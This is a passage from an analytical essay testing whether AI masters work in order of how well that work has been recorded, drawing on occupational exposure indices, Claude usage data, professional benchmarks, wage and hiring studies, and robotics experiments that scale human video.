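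In May, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) made the most direct criticism of the whole approach in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*. They object to asking a model for its opinion without giving it evidence. In their tests, raising the setting that controls how random a model's answers are from 0 to 1 changed the label on more than 20% of tasks. When they gave the models relevant news articles, research abstracts and survey facts about each workplace, the figure fell below 1.6%. On 200 tasks where the two methods disagreed, the majority of five human judges preferred the evidence-based label 70.1% of the time. However, the judges were the researchers and members of their group, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

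Stable answers aren't necessarily better. In the same team's next study, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (November 2026), seven models rated 18,796 tasks with and without the evidence, and the team compared the results with the tasks people bring to Claude. Adding evidence mostly lowered the scores. It brought their size closer to usage but hardly changed the order of occupations, and the ranking of individual tasks got slightly worse if anything. Adding evidence would therefore help very little in testing the scarcity rule.

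The evidence is also uneven because journalists write much more about AI in offices than about AI on building sites. A low score for a physical job may therefore only mean that nobody has written about AI in that job.

The November study's main finding concerns how much credit to give tasks that would need extra software, a number that no evidence can settle. Eloundou and colleagues gave these tasks half credit. If an occupation counts as exposed when its score is above 0.5, their ratings put 36.2 million American workers in exposed occupations. The figure is 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

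The weight also affects how occupations rank. The rank correlation between the November index and the 2023 scores is 0.92 at half credit but only 0.54 at zero credit. Individual jobs can score very differently even at the usual half credit. Court reporters drop from 0.96 in the 2023 scores to 0.21 in the version of the November index that the team adjusted to match Claude usage, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

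### What a list of tasks leaves out

All of these methods start from O*NET's written statements, and this limits them more than the choice of rater does. If workers can't put a skill into words, it won't appear in those statements. For example, one of O*NET's tasks for computer systems engineers is to monitor a system's operation to detect potential problems. A good engineer may notice that a server is responding a little oddly, long before anything fails, and be unable to explain how they noticed. The statement mentions monitoring but doesn't describe that skill.

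Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that a breakdown into tasks may omit skills that are "tacitly required" to do a job well, in which case their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), who quote this admission in *AI Exposure Scores*, add that people using the scores haven't repeated the warning, and that a list of tasks also leaves out whatever connects one task to the next.

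The omission probably biases the ratings for the scarcity rule by making jobs that depend heavily on tacit knowledge look better recorded than they are. A model asked how much data exists for "monitor system operation" will base its answer on manuals and log files, which cover only the part of the work that people can describe.

O*NET is also limited to American jobs, described in American terms. It has no separate category for data workers, as Lund and colleagues point out, so it misses many of the people who prepare AI's training material.

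### Counting recordings instead

A better measure would estimate, for each task, how many hours of step-by-step recordings existed on a given date and how many of those hours developers could get. This would avoid many of the problems with written statements, because a camera can capture tacit skills. The measure should also give some weight to recordings of closely related work.

The measure should also report each core task separately, because an average can obscure a task that nobody has recorded. Under Schaal's formula, an occupation with nineteen core tasks that score 2 and one that scores 0 gets 1.9 out of 2.

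A rough count might be enough, such as whether a task has no recordings or has dozens, thousands or millions of hours.

No published index appears to measure how well an occupation is recorded. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) come closest in *Who Delegates to AI?*. They collected 3.8 million "skill" files from public GitHub projects, each of which tells an AI agent how to carry out a procedure, and kept the roughly 888,000 that concerned work. Software then represented the meaning of each file's description and each of nearly 18,000 O*NET task statements as a list of numbers, and measured how close the descriptions were to the task statements. The result shows which occupations' tasks most resemble the procedures people have already written for agents.

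These files would be a poor stand-in for recordings because they are written instructions, which capture codified knowledge, and people write them mainly for work that AI can already do. But someone could apply the same matching method to the captions of training videos or the catalogues of screen-recording datasets and get a rough count for every task in O*NET.

Computer work would be the easiest place to start. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), which compares how people and AI agents do the same work, narrowed O*NET to 2,131 computer tasks in 287 occupations. It estimated that five broad skills, such as writing and data analysis, cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. A similar calculation could estimate what share of a job's tasks appears in a given set of recordings. But this method leaves out physical work, where the scarcity rule predicts the biggest gaps.

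The harder obstacle is that the most useful recordings are private. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that Meta has begun capturing its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents, and outsiders can't count those hours. Economists are already building theories that depend on how much data exists for each task. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models each task as having its own stock of data, which grows as people do the work and spills over to other tasks. The model is sensible, but nobody has measured the stocks.

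Until someone does, we can test the rule only on broad groups of work whose ranking isn't in doubt. Lund and colleagues report that model raters are most consistent about purely physical and purely linguistic work, and disagree most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with physical tasks, such as nursing. Programming is clearly better recorded than plumbing, but placing nursing between them is still close to a guess.

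## Has AI taken up well-recorded office work first?

People record some kinds of office work much more than others. Programmers leave commits and support agents leave chat logs, while managers do much of their work in meetings and private conversations that nobody writes down. If the scarcity rule is right, AI should have taken up programming and customer support early and management late.

We can check this against what people use AI for, how its work compares with professionals' work, and what has happened to jobs and pay. Comparisons with professionals come closest to measuring mastery, because use, jobs and pay all depend on many things besides what AI can do.

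### What people use Claude for

In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular publication on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) reported that computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of use but 4% of US employment. Management accounts for 4% of Claude sessions and 7% of employment. Managers do use Claude, as they made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's survey, but they seem to use it mostly for things other than managing.

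This is roughly what the scarcity rule predicts, but the ranking of individual occupations is more surprising. In Anthropic's data for May 2026, document management specialists ranked first.

| Occupation | Share of Claude use | Tasks with measurable use | A task with use | A task without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document management specialists | 5.1% | 8 of 23 | Searching databases | Finding out what a department needs from its document system |
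| Librarians | 4.2% | 7 of 30 | Answering reference questions | Checking books in and out |
| Rental clerks | 2.7% | 4 of 16 | Recommending products | Inspecting and adjusting rental items |
| Editors | 2.6% | 10 of 21 | Rewriting copy | Hiring writers and negotiating contracts |

Rental shops are surely not among the heaviest users of AI. Anthropic matches conversations to O*NET tasks regardless of the user's job, so someone who asks Claude which drill to buy may count as a rental clerk, and someone who looks up a date may count as a librarian. The data is still a reasonable guide to which tasks people bring to AI, which is what the scarcity rule is about, though it is a poor guide to what rental clerks do with AI.

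The tasks within each occupation fit the rule fairly well. Among editors' tasks, rewriting copy, proofreading and checking facts show measurable AI use, but negotiating contracts and conferring with colleagues about where a story should go show none. Editors negotiate and confer mostly by talking, and few of those conversations are recorded. But a simpler explanation fits almost as well, that people bring Claude work they can do by typing. A chatbot can't hand someone a library book, however many recordings it has learned from. Cataloguing books fits the rule poorly, because it shows no measurable use even though libraries have shared catalogue records for decades.

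Scientists' use of Claude is a slightly better test, because they could type most of their questions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the 207,049 research sessions Anthropic examined, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the share was 48.1%. The scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. Scripts record how data was analyzed, but the thinking that leads to a research idea usually isn't recorded.

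Heavy use is weak evidence that AI has mastered a task. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that usage logs mostly capture skilled people applying expertise they already have. A lawyer who gets a good brief from Claude may have supplied the judgement in the instructions. People also give very different amounts of help to produce the same kind of work. In the June index, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

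### Feasible tasks and actual use

In a March 2026 paper for Anthropic, the economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory combined data on Claude usage with the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Their measure, called observed exposure, counts a task as covered if it was rated as one a language model could speed up and if people use Claude for it enough at work. Use that automates the task counts in full, and use that only assists a person counts half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each. If workers spent 40% of their time on a task that Claude automates, 40% on one it assists with and 20% on one nobody uses it for, the job would score 40% + 20% + 0%, or 60%.

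Computer programmers lead with 75%, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers are also near the top at 67%. This is good evidence for the scarcity rule, because code and support chats are probably the best-recorded kinds of office work. In data entry, the source document and the completed record together contain almost the whole job. But programming is also easy to check automatically, which alone could explain its lead.

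At the other end, 30% of workers have no coverage, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers. We can learn very little about the effect of recordings from these jobs, because Claude has no body and couldn't do their physical work even if it were well recorded.

The gap between feasible and actual use is large even in computing, where 94% of tasks are rated feasible for AI but Claude is used for only 33%. Some of this gap has nothing to do with ability. The 2023 ratings class authorizing drug refills as a task that a language model alone could speed up, and Massenkoff and McCrory agree, but they haven't seen anyone use Claude for it. Legal limits and the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using AI for a task long after AI is able to do it. Ranking tasks by use would therefore place some of them too late in the order AI masters them.

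Anthropic's January 2026 index came closer to measuring mastery because it weighted coverage by Claude's success rate and each task's importance to the job. Data entry keyers scored high again, as did database architects.

Microsoft has published similar data about its Copilot assistant. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) scored 332 work activities on how often people used Copilot for them, how fully it completed them and how much of the work it covered. *AI's Dual Impact on Labor Markets* (Valdes-Bobes, 2025) matched these scores to occupations and found that an increase of one standard deviation in required education went with 42.5 more points on an automation score that combines completion and coverage. This is a substantial effect, since the score has a standard deviation of 100 points. But required education measures codified knowledge, and a well-documented subject may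 still have few recorded demonstrations.

Comparing the same task in different countries could help, since some countries keep better records than others. *Working with AI* doesn't do this, but *Global Automation Atlas* used a language model to judge 18,797 tasks in 124 economies. The model rated automation as more feasible where firms have machinery, digital records and connected systems, and less feasible where a task depends on local knowledge and trusted relationships. These ratings fit the scarcity rule, but they are only a model's estimates. Richer countries also have both better records and more of the other things that help automation, and the records are probably business data more often than recordings of people at work.

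### How AI's work compares with professionals' work

OpenAI built the GDPval benchmark to compare AI with professionals directly. According to Epoch AI, it takes the sectors that contribute most to US GDP and, within each, the highest-earning occupations whose work is mostly digital. It has 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, and each task requires a real piece of work such as a document or a spreadsheet. An expert then ranks two unlabelled versions, one by a model and one by a human professional. In updated results, the best model won or tied roughly 74% of these comparisons.

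*GDPval* (2025) decided which occupations were digital by classifying their O*NET tasks and weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency. Occupations with more manual work had fewer digital tasks. The selection therefore removed most of the jobs that the scarcity rule predicts AI will master last, so the benchmark can only compare kinds of desk work.

Within desk work, the scores don't clearly follow the rule that AI masters well-recorded work first. Claude Opus 4.1, the leading model in the first results, came close to human performance in nearly every sector and did particularly well in retail, wholesale and government, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. None of those three sectors is known for publishing records of its work.

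The results by file format fit the rule less well. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that Opus 4.1 won only 14% of the plain-text comparisons, against 45% for Excel files, 46% for PDFs and 48% for PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. Language models have learned mostly from text, but the amount of text in the training data didn't predict where these 2025 models would do well. Graders may have favored good formatting, which plain text has little room for, and the plain-text tasks may also have been harder.

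The tasks in GDPval are also easier than most real work in one respect. Transformer found that models did best on discrete, well-defined projects that came with all the necessary context. Employees usually have to find that context themselves, often from old messages or colleagues.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade an employee. The best models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong tested six models, including the two named in the title of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Missing context probably explains part of the shortfall, but we can't tell how much from these scores.

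Tax is a useful case because its rules are codified but its best demonstrations are confidential. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives AI agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, and they must investigate clients' records and identify issues the clients may have overlooked. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. A pass requires at least 95% on the grading rubric, a strict threshold that many human accountants might also miss. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits when models appear to need more of it.

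AI has been shown doing simpler tax work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes a demonstration of the model filling in a Form 1040, the standard US income tax return. The form's instructions explain each step, but noticing that a client has forgotten a foreign partnership takes judgement that accountants exercise on private files.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to testing complete jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had done professionally, each with its brief, input files and finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026,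 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Test | Work | What the score measures | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single pieces of desk work, with context supplied | Wins and ties against a professional | about 74% |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Real work at a research group | Average score on a grading rubric | 65% |
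| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Work at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Professional tax assignments | Attempts with at least 95% on the rubric | 10.8% |

These scores measure different things, so they are not a sound basis for ranking the four kinds of work. A model that completes about two-thirds of every rubric would score 65% on Epoch's test and 0% on Surge AI's.

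### Are the weak spots the poorly recorded ones?

The freelance projects allow a better comparison, because a single standard applies to very different work. The earliest successes were mostly in sound effects, separating vocals from music, logos and advertisements, report writing and data retrieval. The Center for AI Safety also shows newer models' work on three projects: a ring design, an animated advertisement, and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Fable 5 did visibly better on these than earlier models, but the center says none of its three deliverables would pass as finished work.

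This result seems odd at first under the scarcity rule. Step-by-step recordings of designers drawing logos or architects building 3D models are much rarer than the finished logos and models. If only these recordings mattered, logos should have been as hard for AI as floor plans.

The likely explanation is that an image generator learns from millions of finished pictures and can produce a new one without following the designer's steps. An architect's client wants a dimensioned plan and a 3D model whose walls meet, which a picture can't supply. On the bathroom project, for example, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed, untextured block.

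So the scarcity rule needs an exception for work that a model can produce in one go, because the model can learn it from finished products alone. A forecaster who counted only recordings of steps would have expected AI to take up logo design far later than it did. For work that takes a sequence of actions, a shortage of recorded steps is still a plausible reason for failure.

Some of the other weak spots fit that description. The center lists transcribing music and playtesting real-time games as jobs that a skilled person can do quickly but models still can't do. Most gameplay video online lacks the player's button presses. Success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the human completion time increased, so long projects weren't failing just because they had more steps that could go wrong.

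AI's progress at operating ordinary software is harder to explain. The scarcity rule predicts that AI would master this skill late, because few people have published recordings of their clicks and keystrokes. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. AI companies may have bought recordings or let the models practise, but outsiders can't tell which.

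The same uncertainty affects the rise in Remote Labor Index scores. Some of the gain came from giving the newer agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. The rest could reflect better learning or private training data. Nobody seems to have published a study that relates scores on any of these benchmarks to the amount of training data for each kind of task, so the comparison relies on guesses about what the models were trained on.

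### Young workers and textbook knowledge

A well-known explanation of AI's effect on jobs resembles the scarcity rule. The Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen suggest that AI may replace codified knowledge first and leave the tacit knowledge that comes from experience. This would hurt young workers, who have mostly codified knowledge to offer.

In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, a February 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis explains how the same software could hurt one worker and help another. Matching a company's books to its bank statements may be the most skilled task a new accountant does but a chore for a senior one. If AI takes it over, the senior accountant has more time for difficult clients, and the firm has less reason to hire a new accountant.

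Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied payroll records from ADP. According to Anthropic's summary of their results, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% to 16% in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because hiring slowed. Employment of older workers in those occupations did not fall.

The codification hypothesis sorts knowledge by whether people have written it down, while the scarcity rule sorts tasks by whether anyone has recorded people doing them. How a good customer support agent calms an angry customer is hard to put in a manual, but chat logs record it, and support is near the top of the usage rankings. Tax work has thorough written rules, but its files are private, and models still do poorly on difficult assignments. Both cases fit the scarcity rule better than the codification hypothesis, though two cases are limited evidence.

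Employment data can't show whether AI takes up work first because it is codified or because it is recorded, since junior staff tend to do work that is both. They write drafts, fill in spreadsheets and save the files. Senior staff make more of their decisions in meetings.

It is also uncertain how much of the fall in hiring is due to AI. Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of American households, to compare the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI with the 30% who had none. After ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, a difference that was only just statistically significant. They found no such fall among workers over 25. The unemployment rate among young workers in exposed occupations stayed flat.

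Young people who don't get these jobs may stay in their old ones, take different ones or go back to school. People also often report job changes inaccurately in surveys. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Those companies employ many people in exposed occupations. When they slow down, they usually stop recruiting graduates before they lay off experienced staff, which would look much like the effect of AI. Davis cites Tyler Atkinson, a colleague at the Dallas Fed, who found that young people's employment fell because fewer of them found jobs, not because of layoffs. That agrees with the Stanford finding but doesn't identify the cause.

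Anthropic's own hiring gives a clearer link to AI, though it is one company and it makes AI itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that its hiring managers increasingly value autonomy and judgement over technical expertise. By August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. This suggests the company also prefers experienced people because it now needs reviewers more than it needs people to write first drafts.

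### Pay and the value of experience

Davis tested the hypothesis with wages. Average US pay rose by 7.5% between autumn 2022 and his article, but by 16.7% in computer systems design, where employment fell by 5%. If AI were simply replacing workers there, pay should have fallen too. Across 205 occupations, he found no relationship between AI exposure and wage growth since 2022.

Davis then separated occupations by their experience premium, the percentage gap between experienced and entry-level pay. The median premium is 40%, with premiums below 10% for fast-food cooks and dry cleaners and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. He reasoned that a high premium means a job depends on tacit knowledge, so exposure to AI should be better for pay in those occupations.

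His regression allows the effect of exposure on wage growth to change with the premium. The published estimates imply roughly this line, where P is the premium in percent:

effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure = −0.28 + 0.0058 × P

Where experience earns no premium, higher exposure is associated with annual wage growth that is 0.28 percentage points lower. At the median premium of 40%, the effect is −0.05 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It turns positive at a premium of just under 50% and reaches 0.2 points at the 90th percentile of the premium. These effects are small compared with the general rise in wage growth, which averaged 2.2 points above the pre-pandemic trend.

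Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen would expect this pattern, but the experience premium is a rough proxy for tacit knowledge. Experienced lawyers earn more partly because clients know them, and a reputation isn't a skill AI could learn. Union pay scales can keep the premium low in trades where experience matters a lot. The premium also misses tacit skills that people learn quickly, such as a fast-food cook's hand movements.

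The positive effect at the top could also come from a change in the mix of juniors and seniors. Suppose an occupation has four juniors who earn $50,000 and six seniors who earn $100,000, so that average pay is $80,000. If employers stop replacing juniors and two of them leave, the average rises 9.4%, to $87,500, even though nobody gets a raise. If the seniors earn only $55,000, the same change raises the average by 1.4%. So when AI, or anything else, slows junior hiring, average pay will grow faster in occupations with a high experience premium. To the extent that Davis's wage figures average over juniors and seniors, this effect would produce some of his result.

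*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, measuring exposure with Claude usage data instead of ratings. After 2023, real wage growth fell by an average of 6.7% in heavily exposed occupations, but the study found no effect on employment. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and insignificant for top earners. Low-paid jobs often have small experience premiums, so this is loosely consistent with Davis. The 24.3% fall among service workers looks less reliable, because Claude gets little use in most service jobs and the estimate probably depends on few occupations.

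Even a perfect wage study would test the scarcity rule only indirectly. Pay can fall in a job that AI does badly, for example because workers displaced from another occupation move into it. It can also rise in a job that AI has mastered, if customers want a person to take responsibility for the result.

### Do experienced workers have something AI lacks?

Another way to test the role of tacit knowledge is to ask workers. In Anthropic's June survey, workers estimated the share of their tasks that AI could do. Estimates from people with at least 15 years of experience were about 10 percentage points lower than those from people in their first year. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

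The survey linked answers from a large but unrepresentative sample of about 9,700 people to their use of Claude. People may also overrate how hard they are to replace, and senior staff do different tasks from beginners. Experience hardly affected how much progress people expected over the next year, which is surprising because one might expect veterans to predict slower progress if tacit knowledge were a lasting barrier.

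Valdes-Bobes tested the hypothesis more directly with Microsoft's Copilot data. He expected AI to automate less and assist more in occupations that require more experience. He measured experience by the months of related work a job requires and the length of its on-the-job training. The results contradicted both predictions. A one-standard-deviation increase in experience went with 8.4 more points of automation and slightly less use of Copilot, which he treated as a measure of assistance.

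He suggests that much of modern experience consists of routines, such as familiar software patterns, that AI can learn. That could fit the scarcity rule, since office routines leave many records. But 8.4 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and his test is less precise than it looks because its 107,901 observations cover only 738 occupations. Each occupation appears once for every combination of industry and area in which it has data, with the same Copilot score each time, so the statistical tests count the same information repeatedly. The paper is also an unfinished draft.

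Comparing different occupations, such as electricians and accountants, also can't test Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's hypothesis, which is about junior and senior people in the same occupation. Construction managers, electricians and police officers are among the occupations with the most experience by his measure, and Copilot's users probably ask it for very different things from the work that takes those people years to learn.

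## Is physical work late because it was never recorded?

Manual work should be the strongest case for the scarcity rule. Plumbers, cooks and mechanics leave almost no recorded demonstrations, and robots still do very little of their work. But Moravec's paradox also predicts that AI will master manual work late, so the order in which AI masters jobs isn't enough to show whether missing recordings are the cause. Robotics offers better evidence on this question than office work, because researchers have trained the same robot model on different amounts of recorded work and measured how well each version did.

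### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data comes from Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his 2025 *Science Robotics* editorial, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. He says a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data.

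Goldberg takes the conversion from Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and it's easy to check. Someone who read 240 words a minute and never slept would get through about 126 million words a year. Over 100,000 years that makes 12.6 trillion words, which is near the bottom of Patel's range for leading models. (In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg counts only the text, so the figure is a rough one.)

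The robot side of the comparison has grown since. Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in a single year, according to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. That is about eleven years of continuous recording. The chipmaker NVIDIA has trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video, which is filmed from the worker's own viewpoint. That is 2.4 years of continuous video, and the other side of the comparison is about 42,000 times larger.

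All of these ratios assume that a model learns as much from an hour of watching someone's hands as from an hour of reading. Nobody knows whether it does. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 pictures, but most are almost identical to the one before. An hour of reading might cover twenty subjects, while an hour of film from the apron packer in Karur covers one. But a robot that only has to pack aprons needs far less data than the whole internet contains.

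Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data from robots that have sorted more than 100 million packages. He puts the largest dataset at only one year, presumably because he was counting only varied data for general-purpose robots. Ambi has plenty of recordings of package sorting but none of most other jobs, so the data gap is mainly a lack of variety.

### What a video leaves out

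A film of a plumber at work is a recorded demonstration, but it contains much less information than a robot needs. Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control, records more. A computer saves the camera images and the position of every robot joint, and some systems also save readings from touch sensors. A model trained on this record learns which movements the robot's motors should make when the cameras show a particular scene.

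A video of human hands records only images, so researchers have to reconstruct the movements from them. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), the NVIDIA project, used software to estimate how the camera moved and where 21 points on each hand were in three dimensions. Another program then calculated how a robot hand with 22 joints would have to bend to match. A robot also measures its own joint positions as it works. Human videos lack these readings, so the model was given a placeholder instead.

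This recovers movement but not force. A hand holding an egg looks much the same whether it is pressing lightly or about to crack the shell. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water, and that nobody can yet extract finger movements from ordinary video that precisely. He estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, so if video were enough, about a third of the gap would already be closed.

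Skilled people often can't explain what a video recording misses. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can’t Do Science* (2026) describes a Harvard graduate student who has implanted tiny lenses in mouse brains hundreds of times. Asked what makes a good surgery, she said, "You go based on vibes." A camera above the table could show where her instruments went, but not how much resistance she felt.

The evidence that robots mostly need a sense of touch is weaker than I would expect from Goldberg's argument. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, a December 2026 paper, lists scores on Bench2Dex, a simulated test of robots with multi-fingered hands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 model succeeded 29.7% of the time with touch readings and 27.2% without them, while the paper's own model reached 51.4% without touch. Simulators model contact poorly, though, so real touch readings may help more than simulated ones.

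### What more video buys

Zheng and colleagues trained versions of a vision-language-action model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. This type of model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Each version then learned five tasks from teleoperated robot demonstrations: rolling up a T-shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. Most tasks had 100 demonstrations, but rolling up a T-shirt had 20.

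The average task completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. The score gives partial credit, so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. A robot that grasps a bottle and turns the cap three times without getting it off scores 0.6.

The researchers also measured how well each version predicted hand movements in videos it had never seen, and fitted a formula to the errors:

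L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

L is the prediction error and D is the amount of training video. The fit is almost perfect (R² = 0.998). The paper gives D in hours, but the error would then fall below zero at about 3,000 hours, which is impossible, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. If so, the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000 hours.

The paper reports no sign of diminishing returns, which is true per doubling of the data, but each doubling takes twice as many hours as the last. The completion score rose by about 0.095 per doubling. If that continued, it would reach 1 at roughly 170,000 hours, or 19 years of video. The final gains will probably be harder to get, and the score covers only five tabletop tasks, but 19 years is far less than 100,000 years. The formula can't hold for anywhere near that much video, since the error would reach zero after about 340 years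 of it.

The project's most quoted result is that a robot folded shirts with 88% success after a single robot demonstration. But its model had also trained on the 20,854 hours of video, about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks with matching cameras, and 100 demonstrations of the shirt task by people. With the same preparation for each bottle, the robot unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time. Versions that skipped either the large video set or the matched recordings failed at both tasks. One robot demonstration was enough only because the model had already trained on so many human demonstrations, which is roughly what the scarcity rule would predict.

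A second experiment was much less encouraging. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied only the human video, from 1% to 100% of a pool of about 1,850 hours. With a hundred times more human video, success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for vision-language-action models and from 39.6% to 45.4% for world-action models, which also learn to predict what the camera will see next.

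Each of those rises is 13 or 14 extra successes in 240 attempts, which could easily be luck. The errors on held-out robot recordings are more informative. Predictions of where the wrist would move improved, with errors about 20% lower on real-robot data. Predictions of how the wrist would turn and what the fingertips would do did not consistently improve.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons. Software that estimates hand positions from video makes small errors, which matter little when an arm crosses a table but can be larger than a slight turn of a fingertip. The adjustments needed to keep hold of an object also differ between human and robot hands. If Yuan and colleagues are right, even a complete film of the work would leave out some of the skill. A forecaster who counted hours of plumbing video would then overestimate how well plumbing is recorded, because plumbing depends so much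 on the fingers.

However, *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* points the other way on fingers. In this paper, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company GigaAI also held the robot data fixed, and added human video in four equal steps up to 7,831 hours. Performance on four real-world tasks, including dealing cards and picking up eggs, improved at every step. The researchers also added the different parts of the human record one at a time:

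| Training data besides robot recordings | Successes in 80 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No human video | 40 | 50.0% |
| Human video only | 42 | 52.5% |
| Video and arm movements | 45 | 56.3% |
| Video, arm movements and finger movements | 52 | 65.0% |

The video alone made almost no difference. The biggest gain came from finger movements, which software had estimated from the recordings and converted into robot joint angles. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a recording's usefulness depends on how much of the worker's movement it captures.

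Finger data may have helped in Ma and colleagues' experiment, but not in Yuan and colleagues', partly because of its format. Yuan and colleagues trained their models to predict fingertip positions, while Ma and colleagues used joint angles. Zheng and colleagues had compared the two and found that fingertip positions gave less consistent results, because small errors could produce impossible hand shapes. Ma and colleagues also had four times as much video and filtered out hand movements that looked wrong.

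The largest of these studies is *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD. Increasing human video from about 2,000 to 20,000 hours raised its robot's score from 47.8 to 85.6 on familiar tasks and from 37.6 to 60.2 on unfamiliar variations. The paper reports no sign of performance levelling off, but gains on unfamiliar variations slowed in its other experiment, which used up to 53,000 hours. Going from 10% to 25% of the video added 10.8 points, and going from 25% to 100% added only 4.7.

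| Study | Hours of human video | What it measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 | Task completion, real robot | 0.30 to 0.71 |
| Yuan and colleagues, vision-language-action | 18 to 1,850 | Success, simulated kitchen | 38.3% to 43.8% |
| Yuan and colleagues, world-action | 18 to 1,850 | Success, simulated kitchen | 39.6% to 45.4% |
| Ma and colleagues | 0 to 7,831 | Success, real robot | 50.0% to 65.0% |
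| *JoyAI-RA 0.5* | 2,000 to 20,000 | Score on unfamiliar variations, real robot | 37.6 to 60.2 |

Yuan and colleagues' range ends about where Zheng and colleagues' begins, so their results may not conflict. Yuan and colleagues' models had also already trained on about 350 hours of robot recordings, which left less for human video to add.

The variety of recordings seems to matter more than the number of hours. When Yuan and colleagues used video from a single source, errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as high as with a similar amount from many sources, although they attribute part of the gap to a difference in robot data. We would expect this if the existing recordings cover too few situations, since ten thousand more hours of apron packing would do little for a robot that has to fix a boiler.

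Together, these experiments are the best support for the scarcity rule so far, because they vary the number of recordings and hold most other things constant, which no comparison of office jobs has done. But they all test the same few kinds of tabletop task, and although they show that recordings help, they don't show that a lack of recordings is the main reason robots can't do a plumber's job.

### What robots could do in late 2026

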